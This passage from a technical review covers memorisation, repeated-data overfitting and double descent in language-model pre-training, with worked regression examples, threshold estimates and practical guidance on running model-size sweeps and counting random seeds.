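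Memorisation is not the same as overfitting. Tirumala and colleagues found that larger models memorised a larger share of the training data before validation loss began to rise. A large network may store a passage with less interference, so the amount it has memorised does not by itself predict its validation loss.

Some of the interference is specific to a single run. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), averaging the predictions of several independently trained models lowered validation loss and reduced its rise late in training. Averaging cancels errors that differ from run to run, so such errors must account for part of the rise. The rest is common to all the models, which trained on the same text.

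### Corpus size and model size

In *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023) tested several possible causes of this degradation separately. They trained T5 models, which learn to fill in missing pieces of text, and measured how often the models correctly predicted hidden tokens in validation text. Every run processed about 34B tokens of C4. One group of models trained on 34B unique tokens, another on 537M tokens repeated 64 times, and another on 134M repeated 256 times.

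Repetition hurt all three model sizes tested, and it hurt the larger models more. Accuracy for T5-Base, the smallest, was 64.6% with unique text and 61.7% when repeating 134M tokens. T5-XL, the largest, did worse on 134M tokens than the mid-sized T5-Large did on 537M, but because the corpus differed as well as the model, this does not show that the larger model would do worse on the same text.

To test the effect of corpus size, Xue and colleagues repeated two corpora the same number of times. The model overfitted badly with 134M tokens but did not degrade with 537M. The paper reports 256 epochs, although its batch size and step count imply 128. The two runs also used different batch sizes, but the researchers repeated the test with a fixed batch size and still concluded that a larger corpus reduces the damage. Better text did not help, as a Wikipedia sample of about the same size led to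 a similar drop on a later question-answering test.

Larger models have more parameters and use more compute per token, and Xue and colleagues tested the two effects separately. They halved the parameters at equal compute by using each layer twice, and doubled them with a mixture-of-experts design, which contains many alternative blocks but uses only a few for each token. When data repeated, the model with fewer parameters degraded less and the one with more parameters degraded much more. When they kept the parameters constant and raised the compute two- and fourfold, the degradation did not clearly increase.

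A mixture-of-experts network differs from an ordinary one in more than its parameter count, which weakens the test. However, pairs of models with similar parameter counts behaved alike. For example, an ordinary model with 784M parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 701M overfitted in almost the same way, although the mixture-of-experts model used 39% of the compute. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) likewise reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data when they use a smaller share of their weights for each token.

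Xue and colleagues kept the training recipe nearly constant, without dropout, and under a single recipe a network with more weights generally fits more of the sample. These results are consistent with the argument that parameter count is a poor measure of what a network has fitted, because the same number of weights can fit very different amounts under different recipes. Adding dropout did recover part of the lost accuracy.

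How strongly corpus size affects the best number of epochs is less clear. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) derives the effect in its title for linear regression. Under Chai and Xiong's formula, if it holds for other values of U, quadrupling the corpus would double the best number of epochs. But in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, the best number for one model size stayed between about 9 and 14 across the corpora tested.

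### A model with context-specific noise

Xu and colleagues describe a small mathematical model in which memorisation crowds out general learning. Each training example has a context part C that occurs nowhere else, a general part S that also occurs in new text, and an answer Y that is either +1 or −1. The predicted score is

score = w·φ(C) + b·S

where φ(C) converts the context into m features, and w and b are the trained weights. Training minimises the average error plus penalties on the squares of w and b, much like weight decay. A larger m stands for a larger network.

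The analysis makes strong assumptions. The number of examples stays fixed while m grows large enough for w to reproduce any set of answers at almost no penalty. Every context in the validation text is new and has φ = 0, so only b·S affects the prediction there. The analysis also assumes that S carries some information about Y.

Under these assumptions, b shrinks to zero as m grows. Both parts can help fit the training answers, and the penalties make the trained model rely more on the part that can do so with a smaller penalty. When m is large, the context part can fit the answers with a very small penalty, leaving almost nothing for S to fit. Training error goes to zero, but predictions on new text become no better than chance.

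The simplest case in the paper shows how this happens. Suppose S is +1 or −1 and matches Y 80% of the time. If the penalty strengths are 1 for w and 0.1 for b, then b = 0.6t/(t + 0.1), where t = 1/(m + 1). The table gives mean squared errors. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1, and the best possible use of S gives 0.64.

| Context capacity, m | Weight on S, b | Training error | Validation error |
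|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.007 | 0.73 |
| 99 | 0.05 | 0.00009 | 0.94 |
| 999 | 0.006 | 0.000001 | 0.99 |

Without the penalty on b, b would stay at 0.6 for every m and validation error would never rise. The model also gets the effect of ordinary weight decay wrong. Making both penalties ten times stronger at m = 9 lowers b to 0.21 and raises validation error to 0.79, whereas much stronger weight decay has lowered validation loss in language models. Xu and colleagues designed the model to explain a different remedy, hiding parts of the input at random so that the network cannot always rely on the context.

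This model also describes only the end point of training, so it cannot predict after how many epochs the loss starts to rise. Because φ is zero for new contexts, memorised details can never cause wrong predictions there, whereas memorising 1937 did cause them for other libraries. Real contexts share words and phrases, so both effects probably contribute to the rise.

### Why this does not explain a rise within one epoch

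Memorising a passage lowers the training loss only when the passage comes round again. In a single epoch without duplicates it never does, so memorisation cannot explain the single-epoch rise that Muennighoff and colleagues found. Xu and colleagues' results show the same pattern at smaller sizes, on 100M tokens:

| Training | 72M | 140M | 257M | 664M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch | 4.87 | 4.96 | 5.03 | 5.02 | 5.30 |
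| 16 or 32 epochs, tuned settings | 3.62 | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 | 3.34 |

The likely cause is optimisation error, which *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) defines as the gap between the network that training produces and the one that fits the training data best. It is part of the estimation error in the two-part split at the start of this section, but it comes from fitting the training data too little rather than too closely.

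At Xu and colleagues' batch size of about 262,000 tokens, one epoch over 100M tokens gives the optimiser only about 380 updates. A learning rate that suits a 72M model can leave a 1.4B model far from its best fit after so few updates. Noise from individual batches can also add to the error, since a short run has little time to average it out.

The single-epoch figures come from one random seed per size, so the small differences in the middle of the range may be due to chance. But the 1.4B model had the highest loss of the five after one epoch and the lowest after 16 epochs with tuned settings, so neither its size nor the limit of 100M tokens made it unavoidable that it would do worse than the smaller models.

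## Double descent: whether the loss falls again at larger sizes

After rising with model size, validation loss can fall again in much larger models. This happens predictably in simple regression and in image classifiers trained until they fit mislabelled images. A second fall is less common in language-model pre-training, and there is little evidence that it takes the loss below that of the best smaller model.

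### The shape of the curve

In double descent, the loss on new data falls as a model grows, rises to a peak and then falls again. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the model can fit its training data exactly. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) introduced the name in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*.

One experiment used random features, which are fixed, randomly chosen functions of the input. Training adjusts only the weight on each feature. With 10,000 MNIST digits, the error peaked at 10,000 features, where the classifier was useless. With more features the error fell again, eventually to a lower level than at any size below that threshold. A small neural network behaved similarly. With 4,000 digits in ten classes, its threshold was about 40,000 weights, or about 50 hidden units, because the network has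 to match ten outputs for each image.

Belkin and colleagues attribute the second fall to smaller weights. Beyond the threshold, many settings of the weights fit the training data exactly. A larger model has more of these settings, including some with smaller weights, which tend to give smoother functions. When they fitted ten data points, the overall size of the weights by their measure was 695 with 40 random features and 159 with 4,000. The curve fitted with 4,000 features also looked much smoother.

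In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same shape in larger networks. They gave wrong labels to 15% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and trained image classifiers of different widths on it for up to 4,000 epochs. As width increased, test error fell, rose and then fell again. Without the wrong labels, the peak on CIFAR-10 shrank to a plateau, though a peak remained on CIFAR-100. Transformers trained for translation also had a peak without added noise, after 80,000 training steps on 160,000 German and English sentence pairs.

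They explain the effect of label noise by arguing that a model at the threshold has effectively only one way to fit the data, so making it fit wrong labels distorts its predictions everywhere. A larger model can fit the wrong labels with less effect on its predictions for other inputs. Ordinary text already has some noise of this kind, since the same words can continue in many ways.

To cover more than parameter count, Nakkiran and colleagues defined effective model complexity as the largest number of training samples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error (in practice, a cutoff of 10%). The procedure includes the architecture, the optimiser and the number of steps. They conjecture that increasing this complexity helps when it is far below or far above the actual number of samples, and may help or hurt when the two are close. They do not know how wide the range where the two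 are close is in general, so a developer cannot use the conjecture to work out how much larger the next model would need to be to get past it.

Longer training also raises effective complexity, so a single large model can pass the threshold during a run. When this happens, its validation loss falls, rises and falls again over the epochs. This is called epoch-wise double descent, while the same pattern across model sizes is called model-wise double descent. For medium-sized models that barely fit the data by the end of training, the loss only falls and then rises, so early stopping suits them. In some runs with 10% label noise, a large model's final error was lower than its first minimum.

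A rise in validation loss does not by itself show whether the loss will fall again. *Deep Double Descent for Time Series Forecasting*, a 2023 paper on transformers that predict quantities such as exchange rates, includes examples of both outcomes. One model's validation loss rose from below 1 to over 2 by about epoch 100, then fell below its earlier minimum. Another model, trained on traffic data, was still overfitting after 1,000 epochs.

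More data can also make a model worse, because fitting a larger corpus takes a larger model, and this moves the peak in test loss to larger sizes. As a result, translation transformers of some sizes had a higher test loss when trained on 18,000 sentence pairs than when trained on 4,000.

Most of these experiments were deliberately run with long training and kept the final model. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the same work, says that the effect appears when training uses no early stopping or regularisation. Early stopping and regularisation are both common when data is limited, so the peak may be lower or absent in a carefully tuned size sweep.

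### The peak in linear regression

Linear regression is simple enough to calculate the whole curve. Suppose there are n training samples with p features each, and every feature is an independent Gaussian random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The correct answer is

y = x·β + ε

where β is the list of p true weights, with squared length r², and ε is noise with variance σ². Least squares chooses the weights that best fit the training answers. If many settings fit exactly, it chooses the one with the smallest squared length, which is also where gradient descent ends up if it starts from zero.

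The excess risk is the expected squared error on new samples minus σ², the part no model can avoid. With these features, it equals the squared distance between the fitted and true weights.

When p is below n − 1, the fitted weights are right on average and only the noise moves them. If X is the table of training features, with one row per sample, the error in the weights is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε. Its expected squared length is σ² times the sum of the p diagonal entries of (XᵀX)⁻¹. For Gaussian features each entry averages 1/(n − p − 1), so

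excess risk = σ²p / (n − p − 1)

When p is above n + 1, the samples determine β in only n of its p dimensions. Least squares sets the rest to zero, which on average loses a share 1 − n/p of the signal r². The noise term has the same form as before, with n and p exchanged:

excess risk = r²(1 − n/p) + σ²n / (p − n − 1)

The table uses n = 100 and σ² = r² = 1. Its last column gives the limit as n and p grow together at a fixed ratio. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues derive this limit in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019).

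| Features, p | Lost signal | Noise | Excess risk | Limit for large n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 110 | 0.1 | 11.1 | 11.2 | 10.1 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The two calculations agree except near the threshold, where subtracting one from a small denominator still matters at n = 100.

At p = n the expected risk is infinite, and an example with two samples shows why. Let the feature rows be (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), and the true weights (1, 0), so both correct answers are 1. Without noise, least squares recovers (1, 0). If noise changes the second answer to 1.1, the only exact fit is (0, 1). An error of 0.1 in one answer has moved the weights by 1.4, because only the second feature differs between the samples, and it differs so little that its weight must change a lot to fit the error. With random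 data, some combination of samples is usually close to this situation when p = n.

Now we add a third feature that is 0 in the first sample and 1 in the second, with a true weight of 0. The smallest weights that fit the noisy answers are about (0.50, 0.50, 0.05), and those that fit the noise-free answers are about (0.50, 0.50, −0.05). The noise now moves the weights by only 0.1, because a small weight on the new feature is enough to fit the difference. But even without noise, the fit no longer recovers (1, 0, 0). As in the formula, the extra feature has reduced the noise term and added lost signal.

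Even after the second fall in the table, the model with 1,000 features does no better than one that ignores the data and always predicts zero. Both have an excess risk of 1.0, while a ten-feature model would have 0.11. Hastie and colleagues show that the risk in this setting is always lowest at a model size below the threshold, however strong the signal.

However, each row of the table is a slightly different problem, because the same total signal is spread over more features. In a fixed problem, a small model leaves out some of the signal, and adding features can recover it. Hastie and colleagues show that the lowest risk can then lie above the threshold. They also study a case in which every feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden variables. In that case, the risk can keep falling beyond the threshold and reach its lowest value in the limit of infinitely many features. Even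 when the risk falls a second time, its lowest value can therefore be on either side of the peak, depending on what the extra features contribute.

### How much a tuned penalty removes

Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the squared length of the weights, much like weight decay. In a direction where the training features have total squared size s, noise with variance σ² adds σ²/s to the least-squares risk, which is very large when s is close to zero. With ridge regression, the noise adds σ²s/(s + λ)² instead, which goes to zero as s does. The penalty also shrinks the true signal, so the best λ balances the error from this shrinkage against the error from noise.

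For the regression above, the best λ is pσ²/r². It reduces the excess risk from 10.0 to roughly 0.6 at 90 features, and from 11.2 to roughly 0.6 at 110.

A different team with the same first author, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved a general result. With the best λ for each size, the expected risk never rises as the model grows. The theorem holds for any number of samples, but it relies on several assumptions:

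- The inputs are Gaussian, with independent features of equal variance.
- The true relationship is linear, with independent Gaussian noise.
- A model of size p uses p random combinations of a larger, fixed set of features.

The random combinations matter more than they may seem to. On average each new one brings in the same amount of signal, whereas in many problems the most useful features come first. As an example of the latter, suppose that the first p features leave out a share (1 + p/n)^(−1.5) of the signal, with r² = 5 and σ² = 1. The missing signal acts as extra noise. Using the limits for large n, the excess risks are:

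| Features per sample, p/n | Least squares | Ridge, best λ at each size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| 0.9 | 28.1 | 3.7 |
| 1.1 | 28.4 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

With least squares, the best size in the table is past the peak, at four features per sample. With a tuned penalty, the peak disappears and the best size is close to where the peak was, but the risk rises slowly after that. Hastie and colleagues likewise report that tuned ridge regression does best at about p = n when the model leaves out part of the signal. Each later feature adds less signal, but the penalty applies equally to every weight.

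A penalty that differs between weights can deal with this. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) fitted polynomials to three simulated problems with different amounts of data. A 15th-degree polynomial with heavier penalties on the higher powers did at least as well as a second-degree polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-degree one on every problem and at every sample size. This supports Muennighoff and colleagues' conjecture that extra parameters do no harm under the best regularisation, but the best regularisation may involve more than choosing the strength of an ordinary penalty.

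The evidence for neural networks is experimental. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues trained five-layer image classifiers on CIFAR-100 for a million steps, without label noise. With little or no weight decay, test error showed a clear double descent as width increased. When the researchers chose the best weight decay for each width, test error fell almost steadily. No single weight decay was best at every width, so test error could still peak in a sweep over widths that uses one value.

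A counterpart of the theorem covers added data. Under similar assumptions, more samples never increase the risk of a tuned ridge regression. But the team constructed a two-feature problem, with heavy noise on one rare feature, in which the risk with the best λ rises from under 8.16 with one sample to over 8.17 with two. The increase is tiny, but it shows that tuning λ does not always prevent added data from raising the risk.

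### Whether the peak comes from counting parameters

Alicia Curth, Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar argued in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) that double descent results from plotting error against parameter count. They replaced the parameter count with a measure of how strongly each prediction relies on individual training labels. With 100 training samples, a prediction that averages all the labels equally counts as one effective parameter, and one that copies a single label counts as 100. When they plotted the error against this measure, the second fall disappeared.

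Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar later extended their measure of effective parameters to neural networks in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024). They approximated a trained network as the sum of many small, linear updates, which let them trace its predictions back to the training labels. Double descent coincided with a growing difference between the number of effective parameters a network used on training images and the number it used on new ones.

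Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that double descent has little practical relevance. They point out that it generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, including those of Kaplan and colleagues and of Hoffmann and colleagues, and suggest that regularisation and early stopping may be the reason. A simpler reason in Hoffmann and colleagues' runs is that the models trained for less than one epoch and came nowhere near fitting their training text exactly, so their loss curves could not have had a peak at the interpolation threshold. Those runs are therefore weak evidence about whether double descent occurs when a model is trained on a small corpus for fifty epochs.

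Wilson, by contrast, argues that double descent is real and needs no special theory of neural networks, since it also occurs in linear models with random features. In both kinds of model, effective dimensionality falls as the loss falls for the second time. He says a larger model can represent more functions and also has a stronger bias towards simple ones, and that both properties can improve its predictions.

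Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, take a position between the two. They object that the measure in *A U-turn on Double Descent* depends implicitly on the error on new data, so a plot against it can never have a second fall. Their own measure uses only the model's features, and is higher the more those features differ between inputs. For a neural network, they use the gradients of its output as features and average over training, giving more weight to steps that lowered the loss more.

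When error was plotted against this measure, double descent remained for random features and random forests but disappeared for neural networks and gradient boosting. Past a certain width, larger networks were less complex by this measure. Allerbo and Schön also found a flaw in Belkin and colleagues' neural-network experiment on MNIST. Networks below the threshold started from the trained weights of the next smaller network, while those above it started from random weights. The second fall in error began exactly where the starting weights changed. When Allerbo and Schön used random starting weights for all networks on CIFAR-10, error still fell twice as width increased.

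Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "complexity" should mean. This matters less to someone choosing a model size, because plotting the loss against a different measure of complexity does not change the loss of a network with a given number of parameters. If the loss peaks at 100M parameters and is lower at 1B, the developer still has to choose between those two sizes.

Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, attribute much of the peak to using a single fitted model. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels, so the best possible prediction gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, for a loss of 2.30 nats. Near the threshold, ordinary networks had an average loss of 8.66 nats because they gave high probabilities to classes that were usually wrong. They then used a noisy form of training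 that approximates sampling from all plausible settings of the weights. Averaging the predictions of eight such runs gave a loss of 2.30 nats.

A plain average of ordinary networks helped less quickly. With 20% random labels, it took about 32 networks to remove the rise in error between two widths near the peak. With fully random labels, 16 networks were not enough to remove the rise in loss.

### Repeating a small part of a large corpus

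The most detailed language-model evidence comes from Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. They trained every model on 100B tokens. In the main experiment, 90B were fresh text and 10B came from a small subset repeated many times, so 100 repeats meant a subset of 100M tokens and 1,000 repeats meant one of 10M. They measured loss on separate text that contained none of the repeated passages.

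Repeating the subset a few times or very many times did little damage. The damage was greatest in between, at about 100 repeats for a model with 800M parameters. At that point, its loss was nearly as high as that of a 340M model trained without the repetition, although only a tenth of the larger model's training text came from the subset.

Hernandez and colleagues express the damage from repeated data as effective model size, the size of a model that reaches the same loss when trained on unique text. With 1,220 repeats, models of 10M to 100M parameters performed like models 0.55 times as large, but at 1B parameters the factor recovered to 0.8. With 122 repeats, the damage began at about 100M parameters and was centred on 1B.

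This is a second improvement relative to the expected scaling, but the loss need not have risen with model size. At a factor of 0.55, a 100M model performs like a 55M one, which is still better than any 10M model, and at 0.8 a 1B model performs like an 800M one. The larger models in this series improved less than expected for their size, and the shortfall was greatest in the middle range.

The number of repeats that does harm falls as models grow, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the parameter count. The fitted range in which the damage is at least half its maximum runs from about 140 to 5,100 repeats at 100M parameters, and from about 40 to 1,600 at 1B. Extrapolating to 175B parameters, the size of GPT-3, puts the lower boundary at about two repeats, assuming 100B training tokens. That is far outside the measured sizes, so the figure is more a warning about carelessly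 repeated passages than a forecast.

The researchers suggest why the damage is greatest in the middle range. By their rough figures, an 800M model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and a 400M model has 2.2. If the larger model memorises the repeated tenth of the data perfectly and becomes as bad as the smaller one on everything else, its average training loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly below 2.0. Training can therefore favour memorisation even though it halves the model's effective size. A very small subset takes little capacity to memorise, and the model cannot memorise a large one that is seldom repeated. Consistent with this, the damage was greatest where training loss on the repeated text approached zero.

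The test loss of an 800M-parameter model could also fall, rise and fall again within a single training run when 90% of the tokens were repeated between 100 and 10,000 times. When 50% were repeated, the loss levelled off for a long period instead of rising.

Repeated data harmed the models' ability to copy text more than the average loss showed. The researchers tested copying by giving the models the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel 11 times in a row. With only 3% of tokens repeated at the worst rate, effective model size fell by at most a factor of 1.15 on ordinary text but by up to a factor of 3 on the copying test. They linked this to induction heads, which are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. A standard measure of these heads fell by as much as if the model were 32% smaller.

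The effect is easy to see in a one-layer model. The name "Potters" occurs several times in the paragraph, split into "Pot" and "ters". On its last three occurrences, a model trained on unique text gave "ters" a probability above 97%, while one trained with repeated data gave it less than 4%.

Some damage also remained after further training. An 800M model pre-trained with half its tokens repeated at the most harmful rate performed like a model a tenth its size. After the researchers trained such models further on Python code, the models still performed like ones 1.6 times smaller that had learned Python from scratch.

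These runs differ from training on a small corpus, because even with 90% repetition the models were also trained on 10B tokens of fresh text. Muennighoff and colleagues repeated the whole corpus, and on 100M tokens the loss had an epoch-wise bump, rising at about 200 epochs and falling again later. But the lowest loss in their grid came at 20 to 60 epochs, so training through the bump was no better than stopping before it.

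### An estimate of the threshold for text

For images, Belkin and colleagues' rule puts the threshold where the number of parameters equals the number of samples multiplied by the number of classes. Text has no equally simple rule, but measurements of how much a transformer can memorise allow a rough estimate of the threshold.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on strings of random tokens. Such strings contain no patterns to learn, so any improvement over random guessing must come from memorisation, which they could measure exactly in bits. They gave each model more and more strings until the total it had stored stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised this limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

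They then trained models on real text and found that double descent began when the information in the dataset exceeded this capacity. They varied the amount of text as well as the size of the model, but the same comparison gives a threshold for a fixed corpus:

N at threshold ≈ U × bits to memorise per token / bits stored per parameter

The first quantity is the part of each token that the model cannot predict from general knowledge of the language. For an ideal predictor with a loss of 1.87 nats, the value of E in the C4 fit, this would be 2.7 bits per token. For a model with a loss of 3.75 nats, like the best one in Kim and colleagues' standard sweep, it would be 5.4 bits.

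The second quantity is also uncertain. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for very small transformers on random data, and notes that this is the amount they did store, which may be less than they could. For 200M unique tokens, the estimates are:

| Bits to memorise per token | Threshold at 3.6 bits per parameter | Threshold at 0.8 bits per parameter |
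|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 150M | 675M |
| 5.4 | 300M | 1.35B |

The estimated threshold is roughly one to seven parameters per token, but nobody has measured it directly on a corpus of this size. Hernandez and colleagues' results offer a partial check. The subset they repeated 122 times had about 82M unique tokens, which puts the estimated threshold at 60M to 120M parameters, assuming 3.6 bits per parameter. The damage began at about 100M. With 1,220 repeats, the estimate is 6M to 12M, at the lower end of the range where they found the most damage.

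A model large enough to memorise a corpus may not have memorised it. Kim and colleagues' standard sweep on 200M tokens went from 150M to 1.4B parameters, covering the whole range in the table, but the loss rose by only about 0.02 nats at the end. Those models trained for four or eight epochs, probably too few to fit the text exactly. In Xu and colleagues' tuned runs on 100M tokens, the loss fell at every step from 72M to 1.4B parameters, again with no sign of a peak.

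Models far past the estimated threshold did not beat the best smaller models either. Muennighoff and colleagues' largest model had 70 parameters per unique token, ten times the highest estimate of the threshold, but the best models in their grid had between 1.4 and 4.2. On MNIST, Belkin and colleagues' rule gives a threshold of 600,000 parameters for the full training set. Bryant and Liu trained networks far larger than that, but their best network had about 250,000 parameters. They trained for about 17 epochs, which may have been too few for their largest networks to reach the stage at which a second fall begins. Ni and colleagues did see a second fall in a minority of their diffusion-model runs, but not when they took the best epoch count for each size.

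## How to run a size sweep and find the cause of a rise

When a larger model does worse in a size sweep, the cause may be its extra parameters, unsuitable training settings or chance. These causes are much easier to tell apart if the runs differ in little besides model size.

### Setting up the runs

Every model in the sweep should train on the same corpus and predict the same validation text, held out from the same source. Kim and colleagues used one set of 1,024 sequences, about 4M tokens, in all their experiments. The training corpus should exclude any passage that also occurs in the validation text, as Chai and Xiong ensured for exact matches. Such leaks mostly help larger models, because they memorise in fewer passes, so a leak is more likely to hide a rise in validation loss than to create one.

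A second held-out set is also worth using. Choosing the lowest of many losses on one set favours settings that happen to suit its text, so the chosen loss is typically slightly lower than it would be on new text. Chai and Xiong chose their recipes on one set and reported losses on another.

A sweep should space its sizes by a constant factor, because going from 100M to 200M parameters changes the loss far more than going from 1.0B to 1.1B. With a factor of two, seven sizes cover 50M to 3.2B. The range should include at least two sizes above the one with the lowest loss. Kim and colleagues' standard sweep had only one, so their evidence for a rise depends on a single 1.4B model.

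Depth and width should grow together. Xu and colleagues multiplied both by the same factor, from 6 layers of width 512 to 24 layers of width 2,048, which kept the width at about 85 times the number of layers. Doubling both gives about eight times as many weights outside the embeddings. Multiplying both by about 1.26 doubles those weights, for example by going from 12 layers of width 1,024 to 15 layers of width 1,280.

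Each size needs its own search over at least the learning rate and the number of epochs. If the lowest loss comes at the edge of the range tried, the search needs a wider range. Xu and colleagues tried 4, 8 and 16 epochs for their 1.4B model on 100M tokens and found 16 best, so more epochs might have lowered its loss further. This doesn't undermine their result, because the model already had the lowest loss of all sizes. If it had done worse than the smaller models, the incomplete search could have been the reason.

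The search should use repeated data if the sweep does. Chai and Xiong compared two optimisers, Muon and AdamW, on a 59M model that processed 3.2B tokens in every run. Muon did better than AdamW on fresh text (1.113 bits per byte against 1.153) but worse with 32 passes over a smaller corpus (1.868 against 1.761).

A run's loss should be recorded only after the learning rate has fallen to its planned minimum. When Kim and colleagues compared two 300M-parameter runs, the one with stronger weight decay had the higher validation loss for most of training but the lower loss at the end, so a comparison halfway through would have favoured the wrong recipe.

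The sweep should record training loss as well as validation loss. Training loss is better measured by testing the finished model on a fixed sample of its training text, with dropout switched off, because the usual running average includes batches from earlier in training, when the model was worse.

Diagnosing a rise requires both losses, because a bad model can have a small gap between them. Chai and Xiong trained some models by repeating each chunk of the corpus several times in a row before moving on to the next. This raised validation loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with ordinary epochs, yet the gap between the losses on new and already used text almost disappeared.

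### How many seeds are enough

Two runs with identical settings end with slightly different losses because the random seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Kim and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.008 nats across five 300M models in which both varied. It was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order did. Using the same data order for every size therefore removes little of the noise.

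If single runs have standard deviation s, and each size has n runs, the difference between the averages of two sizes has a standard error of

s × √(2/n)

Kim and colleagues' 600M and 1.4B models differed by about 0.02 nats. With s = 0.008, the formula gives:

| Runs per size | Standard error | A gap of 0.02, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.0065 | 3.1 |
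| 5 | 0.005 | 4.0 |

A common threshold is about two standard errors, which chance alone exceeds roughly one time in twenty. A gap of 0.02 between single runs is below this threshold, but with three runs per size the same gap would exceed it. If s has to be estimated from those same six runs, the threshold rises to about 2.8 standard errors, and the gap would exceed it only narrowly.

The value of 0.008 is uncertain. Five runs give a 95% interval for the true standard deviation of about 0.005 to 0.024, assuming a normal distribution. If the standard deviation were 0.024, a gap of 0.02 would be only one standard error, even with three runs per size.

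Noise also varies between setups, so it is better to measure it in the setup being used than to rely on a figure from another paper. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a much smaller standard deviation, 0.0027, for a 50M model trained on 6B tokens. In *Straight to Zero* (2025), five seeds of a 111M model gave very similar losses at most settings, but with a high, constant learning rate the training loss sometimes jumped and the model did not always recover.

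If each size has only one run, an outlier at the largest size would look just like a rise in loss caused by size, but with three runs it would stand out from the other two. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) studied language models of five sizes, from 14M to 410M parameters, with ten seeds for each. Training was highly consistent overall, but a few runs were outliers.

Tuning is another source of error. Suppose nine settings are equally good and each gets one run. The lowest of the nine losses will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations below their mean, or 0.012 nats if s is 0.008. A size that gets a longer search therefore has an unfair advantage. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds and leaving the tuning run out of the average avoids this.

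Repeating runs with new seeds adds little to the total work, because only the best size and its two neighbours need repeats. Kim and colleagues' public logs contain 64 runs for tuning epoch count and parameter count. Three new seeds at each of those three sizes would have added nine runs.

The validation set also adds noise, since it is only a sample of text. If the losses of individual sequences have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the average over 1,024 sequences has a standard error of 0.5/√1024, or 0.016. Most of this noise cancels when two models predict the same sequences, because a hard passage is hard for both, so it is better to subtract their losses sequence by sequence. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, their average has a standard error of 0.003.

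### What the two losses show

Once a rise is clearly larger than the noise, training loss helps identify the cause, but it is comparable only between models that trained for the same number of epochs.

| What happens as models grow | Likely cause | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss rises by less than about two standard errors | Possibly chance, so no finding | More seeds |
| Training loss falls and validation loss rises | Overfitting | Fewer epochs or more regularisation for the larger models |
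| Both losses rise | An optimisation fault, such as a bad learning rate or too few updates | A different learning rate, a longer warm-up or smaller batches |
| Validation loss rises at the end of training but not at each model's best checkpoint | The larger models trained for too long | Shorter runs, each with a full learning-rate schedule |

The last row also describes overfitting, but the cause is training for too many epochs. The larger model can still do at least as well as the smaller one if its training stops earlier.

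Chai and Xiong's longest repetition runs are a clear case of overfitting. The runs trained each model size on a fixed number of tokens, either all fresh or from 32 passes over a smaller corpus. With repetition, the final validation loss was 1.4 times the fresh-text loss for a 31M model and 3.8 times for a 472M one. The 472M model's training loss was still falling, so its high validation loss came from overfitting rather than a breakdown in training.

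A rise in validation loss within a single epoch belongs in the third row, because training and validation loss stay close until text repeats, so both rise together. Hidden duplicates are the main exception, because training once on a corpus with many repeated passages is partly like training for several epochs.

The first cause to check is too few updates. Kim and colleagues found that smaller batches, which give more updates from the same text, lowered the loss in single-epoch training, and they stopped at 64 sequences only because their hardware made smaller batches impractical. If halving the batch size removes a rise, a shortage of updates was probably the cause. Training for more epochs is another test, since it also adds updates. If halving the batch size does not remove the rise, the next thing to vary is the learning rate. A sudden jump in the training loss suggests that the rate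 is too high.

### The 1.4B model in Kim and colleagues' sweep

Kim and colleagues found a clear pattern of overfitting in their standard sweep only when they trained all four model sizes for four epochs. At the tuned epoch counts, the training losses went up and down as the models grew, probably because the two smaller models had trained for eight epochs and the two larger ones for four, which gave the smaller models twice as many passes to fit the text.

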